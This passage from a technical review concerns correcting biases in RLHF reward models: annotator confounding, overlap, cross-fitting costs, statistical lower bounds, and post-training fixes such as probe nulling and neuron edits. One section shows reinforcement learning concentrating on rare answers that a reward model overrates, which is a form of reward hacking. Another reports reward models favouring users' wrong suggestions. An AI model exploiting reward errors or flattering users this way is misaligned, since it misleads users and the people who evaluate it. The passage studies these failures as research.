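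Weak overlap causes problems even without confounding. In one of their experiments, the reward depended on truthfulness and instruction-following. As the correlation between the two rose from 0 to 0.9 in the training data, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

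### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The main case study uses Anthropic's HH dataset, in which one group of annotators judged helpfulness and another judged harmlessness. The two groups also worked with different prompts, and the harmlessness prompts often aimed to provoke bad behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier added synthetic labels that judge each type of prompt by the other objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary how often the prompt type matched the annotator's objective, from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data.

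They trained three reward models on 30,000 comparisons at each level. All three received the annotator's objective but not the prompt type. The base model took the objective as an extra input. The second model had a separate output head for each objective. The third, adversarial model also had a penalty for making the objective predictable from its internal representation. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

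| Match in training data | Base, mismatched pairs | Separate heads, mismatched pairs | Adversarial, mismatched pairs | Adversarial, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 66.3 |
| 70% | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 67.6 |
| 80% | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 67.9 |
| 90% | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 68.4 |
| 100% | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 68.4 |

With a perfect match, no model did much better than chance on mismatched pairs, and the adversarial penalty did not help. Accuracy on matched pairs rose at the same time, so a developer who tested only on data like the training set would have seen an improvement.

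The penalty helped most at 80% and 90%, but not all of its benefit comes from removing confounding. At 50%, where the prompt type and the objective are unrelated, it still added 0.8 points over separate heads, probably because it also reduces overfitting.

The study is better evidence about overlap than about hidden confounding. The models were given each annotator's objective, so there was no unmeasured common cause. The study varied how many mismatched examples they could learn from. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that real users don't usually state their objective, and suggest asking users to explain their choices or inferring their objectives from their background.

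### Orthogonal losses and random assignment

An orthogonal loss can correct for who judged a prompt if the common cause is recorded, there is overlap, and the annotator effect adds to the log-odds. A stronger preference among experts for long answers would meet the last condition. In the case study, however, the objective changed the reward itself, so the developer would need a separate reward for each objective.

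An additive orthogonal loss can't correct for noisier choices on hard prompts, just as it can't correct for differences in annotators' sensitivity. Randomly assigning prompts to annotators doesn't help either, because a hard maths problem is hard whoever receives it. To separate difficulty from reward, developers need anchor labels, some other extra measurement, or an assumption such as linear rewards.

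If the common cause is unrecorded, the reliable solution is to assign annotators to prompts at random. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation across a representative population the gold standard. It makes people's objectives independent of the prompts they judge and creates overlap between the two. Annotators can still disagree, so the developer still has to decide whose preferences count.

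*Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that prompts increasingly cover topics that hired annotators may not know, which is one reason to let users judge answers to their own questions. Assigning such prompts to annotators at random may therefore reduce confounding but add noise. Developers could randomize among qualified people only, but the labels then wouldn't show how anyone else would judge the answers.

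Randomising some of the prompts may be a reasonable compromise. With two equally common types of prompt, assigning 20% at random and leaving the rest with the people who wrote them would reduce the match from 100% to 90%. In the case study, that change raised the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched pairs from 53.5% to 58.9%, just over half of the improvement from full randomisation. The base model got only a fifth of its improvement from full randomisation.

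## Whether the method works at foundation-model scale

Even with full records of annotators, display order and prompts, a developer has to train several models to get one debiased reward. This takes little compute for linear heads or small networks, but a typical reward model has billions of parameters. Three other problems are probably harder than compute. The theory covers less when the whole network is trained, overlap is hard to preserve with text, and reinforcement learning can concentrate on rare answers where the reward model's errors barely affect its average error.

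### The number of training runs

Cross-fitting needs two nuisance models, a choice model that supplies $\hat g$ and a centring model that supplies $\hat m$. With five folds, the developer fits each model five times, each time on 80% of the comparisons, then fits the final reward once on all the comparisons. If every fit fine-tunes a full-size network, the procedure takes 11 runs and nine times as much compute as ordinary training ($10\times0.8+1$). Repeating it with five random splits would take 45 times as much.

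Even nine may be too low. When the whole network is trained, the centring model has to predict the current reward difference, which changes during training. Refitting it ten times would take 50 runs instead of five. A small centring model avoids this, and is reasonable if the context consists of the annotator, the display order and a topic label. The choice model is harder to shrink because it has to separate the context's effect from the reward, and so contains a reward model.

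Freezing the network removes nearly all of this computation. The developer runs the pretrained network once over every answer, stores its internal states, and runs all 11 fits on them, training only linear heads. Liu and colleagues' survey of RLHF lists 4,096 numbers per answer for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. At two bytes per number, the million answers in 500,000 comparisons would take up about 8 gigabytes for the 7B model and 16 for the 70B.

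The table assumes that each run makes one pass over the data and that processing an answer without updating the network takes a third as much compute as training on it.

| Version | Network training runs | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 |
| Five folds, two full-size nuisance models | 11 | 9 |
| Five folds, small centring model | 6 | 5 |
| Two folds, two full-size nuisance models | 5 | 3 |
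| Fine-tune on half the data, freeze, cross-fit heads on the rest | 1 | About 0.7 |
| Frozen pretrained network, linear heads | 0 | About 0.3 |

A developer can afford to pay nine times as much to train a reward model once, but not to retrain it every week with several settings.

### What the theory covers in each case

With a frozen network, the target is a list of coefficients, so the theorems of Chernozhukov and colleagues apply most directly and can give confidence intervals. But the theorems assume that the number of coefficients stays fixed as the number of comparisons grows. With 500,000 comparisons and 4,096 coefficients, there are about 122 comparisons per coefficient. PRISM's 42,306 comparisons provide only about ten. At that ratio, logistic regression without a penalty noticeably exaggerates its coefficients even when there are no nuisance parameters, and adding a penalty brings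 back regularisation bias. A developer with a dataset of that size would do better to estimate coefficients for a few dozen features.

The frozen network must also not have been trained on the labels used to fit the heads. Otherwise its features already contain some of those labels' noise, and splitting the data into folds afterwards doesn't remove it. Fine-tuning the network on one half of the comparisons and cross-fitting the heads on the other half solves this. The method then estimates the best reward that is linear in those features, but that reward may still be a poor description of what people want.

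When the developer trains the whole network, only Foster and Syrgkanis's bound on average error applies, and it doesn't provide confidence intervals. The bound takes the error of the final training stage as given, so if gradient descent finds a poor solution, an orthogonal loss doesn't correct it.

### Skipping sample splitting

Cross-fitting accounts for most of the extra runs, so it would help to fit each nuisance model once, on all the data. Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern (2022) prove in *Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators* that this is safe if the nuisance learner is stable enough. The full recipe would then take three runs instead of 11.

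Chen and colleagues require that when one training example is replaced by a fresh one, the change in the score shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, both at the replaced example and at a new one. The usual requirements of orthogonality and nuisance accuracy still apply. The main theorem covers scores that are linear in the target, and an appendix extends it to nonlinear ones such as the logistic score. They also construct an example where the change is exactly of order $n^{-1/2}$ and the argument fails, so this stability condition can't be relaxed in general.

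Bagging is one way to meet the condition. The analyst trains many copies of a learner on random subsamples of size $m$ and averages their predictions. Any one label appears in a fraction $m/n$ of the subsamples, so replacing it changes the average by roughly that fraction. This change is small enough if $m$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$.

The simulations compare no splitting with two-fold cross-fitting, using nearest-neighbour prediction to estimate the nuisance. With 50 observations and subsamples of size $n^{0.49}$, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 91.7% of the time without splitting and 86.6% with cross-fitting. Not splitting was better because each nuisance model had twice as much data. The result reversed when the learner used all its training data instead of subsamples. Without splitting, every point was its own nearest neighbour, so the learner reproduced each label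 exactly and left no residuals for the estimation. The estimate was then off by 0.5 in every dataset, however large. With cross-fitting, the average error was at most 0.02.

A large network fine-tuned for several passes can also memorise its training labels, so the nearest-neighbour failure could occur here too. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that some penalised estimators and some forms of stochastic gradient descent are stable, but this doesn't establish stability for a fine-tuned language model. Stability requires that changing one label move the model's prediction for that comparison by well under $n^{-1/2}$, which is 0.0014 with 500,000 comparisons. A developer could check this by replacing a few labels and retraining with the same random seed, although each check requires another training run.

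Bagging could make the networks stable, but each copy would have to train on fewer than about 700 of the 500,000 comparisons. The theorem also requires at least several hundred copies, and more if their predictions can be extreme. The amount of computation is manageable, since 700 copies with 700 comparisons each amount to about one pass over the data. Accuracy is harder to achieve, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the copies share. For nearest neighbours, Chen and colleagues can guarantee enough accuracy only if the data have fewer than two effective dimensions. A pretrained network should learn much more from 700 comparisons than nearest neighbours would, but it has no comparable guarantee.

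Skipping cross-fitting is easiest to justify for penalised linear heads. Replacing one label changes the fit by an amount of order $1/(\lambda n)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, so a penalty well above 0.0014 would be enough here. But cross-fitting a linear head already takes little compute, so skipping it saves little.

### Whether a better correction exists

Another way to save computing would be to train crude nuisance models and use a correction that tolerates larger errors. Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023), in *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation*, show that this is impossible without knowing something about the nuisance. In their setting, the analyst has two nuisance estimates from any black-box learner, with mean squared errors $r$ and $s$, and knows nothing else about the true functions. One of their targets is the covariance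 between a label and a feature after accounting for context, which is the numerator of $\theta$ in the linear model. They prove that every estimator has a worst-case mean squared error of at least the order of

$$rs+\frac1n.$$

The usual first-order correction reaches this limit, so no other formula can beat it by more than a constant factor. For example, two nuisance models with typical errors of 0.1 leave an error of about 0.01 in the target. With 500,000 labels, the sampling error is about 0.0014, seven times smaller, so more labels help only if they improve the nuisance models.

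The lower bound doesn't contradict the second-order and conditional methods for annotator fixed effects. Those methods make strong assumptions about the nuisance, namely that each annotator has one constant position effect and that choices follow a logistic curve. The lower bound applies when the analyst replaces such assumptions with a black-box network.

Jikai Jin and Vasilis Syrgkanis proved a similar limit for average treatment effects in 2024. With Lester Mackey, they then studied the partially linear model from the earlier examples. Jin, Mackey and Syrgkanis (2025), in *It's Hard to Be Normal*, consider a feature that is either present or absent, and let $\delta$ be the least variance that it can have once the context is known. If the nuisance errors are $\varepsilon_1$ for the feature and $\varepsilon_2$ for the label, no method can guarantee an error below the order of

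$$\frac{\varepsilon_1^2+\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2}{\delta}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta n}}.$$

They also show that the first-order method is essentially the best possible when the unexplained part of the feature is normally distributed, even if its variance is known. Higher-order corrections can do better if that part is non-normal and independent of the context, but a reward model is unlikely to benefit much from them. The spread of feature differences surely varies between prompts, which violates independence, and a random display order makes the differences symmetric, which rules out corrections based on skewness.

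A newer result leaves some room for improvement. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Minimax Risk for Partial Linear Models*, split each nuisance error into approximation error $a$, which remains even with unlimited data, and stochastic error $s$, which comes from having too few labels. Let $\mu$ mark the model of the label and $\pi$ the model of the feature. Apart from sampling error, the usual guarantee is $(a_\mu+s_\mu)(a_\pi+s_\pi)$, while the best achievable error is of order

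$$a_\mu a_\pi+\min\{a_\pi s_\mu+s_\pi^2,\;a_\mu s_\pi+s_\mu^2\}.$$

Suppose the label is hard to model, with approximation and stochastic errors $a_\mu=s_\mu=0.1$, but the feature is easy, with $a_\pi=0$ and $s_\pi=0.01$. The usual guarantee is an error of at most 0.002, while the best achievable error is 0.0001. But if both nuisance models are copies of one large network, with negligible approximation error and the same stochastic error $s$, both formulas give $s^2$, so there is no improvement over the usual guarantee.

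All of these theorems concern linear models or covariances, so they suggest what is possible for the logistic score but don't prove it. Hu and Simchi-Levi's result also requires the feature to keep a minimum amount of variation that the context can't explain, which is hard to ensure with text.

### How text destroys overlap

If the context $W$ includes the text of both answers in the order shown, it determines the feature difference $D$, because the network computes $D$ from that text. There is then no variation in $D$ left for an orthogonal score to use. Gui and Veitch (2022) describe the same problem in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, for studies of how a property of a text affects its readers. Given the full text, the probability that it has the property is either 0 or 1.

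Less extreme contexts can also leave too little variation in $D$. Suppose that in the linear model $D$ has variance 1, the label noise has standard deviation 1, and both nuisance models have typical errors of 0.02 that rise and fall together. If the context leaves a share $\delta$ of $D$'s variance unexplained, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{\delta n}$ and the bias is roughly $0.0004/\delta$.

| Variance of $D$ predicted by context | Standard error, 10,000 labels | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.01 | Bias |
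|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010 | 10,000 | 0.0004 |
| 90% | 0.032 | 100,000 | 0.004 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 1 million | 0.04 |
| 99.9% | 0.32 | 10 million | 0.4 |

In the last row, the bias is 0.4 for a coefficient whose true value is 1, even though the nuisance models would do very well on any ordinary test of prediction. The growth in bias and standard error matches the lower bound of Jin and colleagues, so a different estimator wouldn't avoid this growth.

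Overlap can disappear in practice even when there is ample overlap given the true common causes. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, a 2025 paper, illustrates this with a simulation in which a single hidden factor influences the treatment. The analyst observes the factor only through many noisy proxies, such as the words in a document, and the estimated treatment probabilities move towards 0 and 1. *Text and Causal Inference*, a 2020 review, cites a related theorem that strict overlap vanishes as the number of covariates grows.

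*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) shows that if the best possible classifier predicts the treatment from a text representation with error rate $R$, at most a share $R/\alpha$ of documents can have treatment probabilities between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. For example, if $R$ is 1%, at most 10% of documents have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

In the simulations with Amazon reviews, the treatment was positive rather than negative wording. A language model fine-tuned on the full text gave only 2–6% of reviews an estimated probability of positive wording between 0.1 and 0.9. Hiding the positive and negative words during training and penalizing extreme probabilities raised the share to 87–98%. In one setting, the bias was 0.151 without adjustment, 0.169 with one adjustment that used the full text, and 0.029 with the version that hid those words.

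Removing everything that predicts the treatment doesn't work either. In a separate simulation, Neubrander and colleagues erased all linear information about the treatment from the representation. The bias was 0.110, the same as with no adjustment, because the common causes of treatment and outcome also predict the treatment.

The masking doesn't carry over directly to a reward model, because the model's target is the whole internal state, which no word list defines. The developer can instead choose the context carefully. If the display order is random, the prompt and the annotator's identity can hardly predict which answer is better, so including even the full text of the prompt does little harm. Including properties of the answers is riskier. Adjusting for personal tastes in length, formatting, tone and hedging means adding each of these differences to $W$, and together they may predict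 most of what the reward is meant to measure. A short list of properties chosen in advance is safer than an embedding of the answers.

### Optimising against a debiased reward

Foster and Syrgkanis bound the average error on comparisons like those in the training data, but reinforcement learning changes which answers the language model gives. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, point out that optimisation can systematically favour answers that the reward model overrates, which amplifies the reward model's errors instead of averaging over them. They expect the worst errors outside the region covered by labels.

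A small example shows how far average error can mislead. Suppose the reward is correct for all answers except one rare kind, which makes up one in 10,000 of the original model's answers and which the reward model overrates by 5. The root mean square error is only 0.05. Suppose also that all answers are really equally good. The usual optimum multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\tau}$, so the share of overrated answers depends on the penalty $\tau$:

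| Penalty $\tau$ | Share of overrated answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.25 | Nearly 100% |

Orthogonality reduces one source of error but doesn't change this mechanism. In the earlier example, a nuisance error of 0.1 added about 0.0001 to the average squared error with an orthogonal loss and 0.01 without one. At $\tau=0.5$, the rare answers become about 6,900 times as common. In the worst case, where the nuisance error falls entirely on those answers, its contribution could grow to about 69 without the orthogonal loss and 0.7 with it, and 0.7 isn't small. Correcting for annotators' habits also doesn't help when the reward model overrates an answer because no annotator saw anything like it.

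Formenti and colleagues suggest searching for such errors and having people label them. One language model writes an answer, and another writes an alternative that makes an ensemble of preference models disagree as much as possible. In small experiments with synthetic preferences, the trained models found more comparisons where the ensemble got a clear preference wrong.

The five choice models from cross-fitting could also serve as an ensemble without extra training, but they would probably disagree too little because any two of them share three-quarters of their training data. Ensembles also miss annotator effects that are widely shared. If most annotators favour long answers, every member learns that preference and makes the same mistake. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that the members of an ensemble can all agree and still be wrong.

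### Cheaper corrections to a trained reward model

Two methods from 2026 correct a reward model after training and need no record of the annotators. Both address biases tied to visible features of the answer, such as its length.

Fein and colleagues call the projection described earlier probe nulling. They find a length direction by averaging the network's internal states over verbose correct answers to mathematics questions and subtracting the average over concise correct ones. In an older reward model based on DeBERTa, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on RewardBench 2, a test set unrelated to those questions. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. They regard this as a correction too, because the newer model had penalised correct answers for being long.

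The average accuracy of five reward models on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The paper calls this "non-inferior", but its margin was five points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The test closest to actual use was choosing the best of 64 answers to grade-school mathematics questions. In that test, the average absolute correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

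The reward models were also sycophantic. Even on questions they could answer correctly, they preferred a user's wrong suggestion 24–63% of the time. Projection could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. The rewards also varied with how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models, a bias that Fein and colleagues also class as resistant to linear correction.

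Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons instead. They look for neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. When the reward model scores an answer, they set each of these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to its median activity. They compare this edit with a length penalty that subtracts 0.001 from the reward for each character.

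The table shows results for two reward models, GRM with 2 billion parameters and FsfairX with 7 billion. The win rates are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval. The Llama model was trained by DPO on labels from each reward model in turn. All figures are percentages.

| Reward model | Correction | RewardBench accuracy | Accuracy when the better answer is shorter | Win rate, adjusted for length | Win rate, unadjusted |
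|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 89.0 | 89.3 | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| GRM | Neuron edit | 89.1 | 89.4 | 41.9 | 50.1 |
| GRM | Length penalty | 89.1 | 91.0 | 44.5 | 40.2 |
| FsfairX | None | 86.7 | 77.9 | 37.8 | 49.7 |
| FsfairX | Neuron edit | 86.8 | 78.0 | 39.5 | 51.2 |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 89.7 | 85.1 | 44.0 | 46.9 |

The neuron edit hardly changes accuracy when the better answer is shorter, which is where a length bias should do the most damage. This may be because the edit affects only about 1,900 of the 2.2 million neurons in FsfairX. The length penalty improves accuracy much more in these cases and gives a higher win rate after adjusting for length, but it lowers the unadjusted win rate, while the neuron edit raises both. With the edit, labels from the small reward models trained Llama about as well as labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which gave win rates of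 40.6% and 49.6%. The edit did less for a second language model, Gemma. With GRM's labels, Gemma's adjusted win rate rose by 0.4 points and its unadjusted rate fell by 0.6.

These corrections are easy enough to try on any reward model, but they do not remove the uneven shrinkage caused by annotators with different sensitivities or position effects. The developer still has to decide whether the reward should depend on length or bold text.

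### The missing experiment

No published study appears to combine annotator identity, position and prompt difficulty with cross-fitting in a language reward model. The closest methods are the orthogonal loss for response times and Kallus's method, but neither has terms for individual annotators, and both were tested on simulated choices. *OSCAR* and *DIAL* use real judgments but only rank fixed lists of systems.

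A lack of suitable data may explain the gap, because most preference datasets omit annotator identifiers, display order or both. Measuring difficulty would probably require extra labels as well. Computing requirements don't explain the gap, since a frozen network with linear heads would need less computing than one ordinary training run.

A useful experiment would compare the orthogonal loss with an explicit annotator model that uses the same records. An improvement over plain Bradley-Terry training would not show that orthogonality helps, because it could come entirely from the information about who gave each label and in what order.
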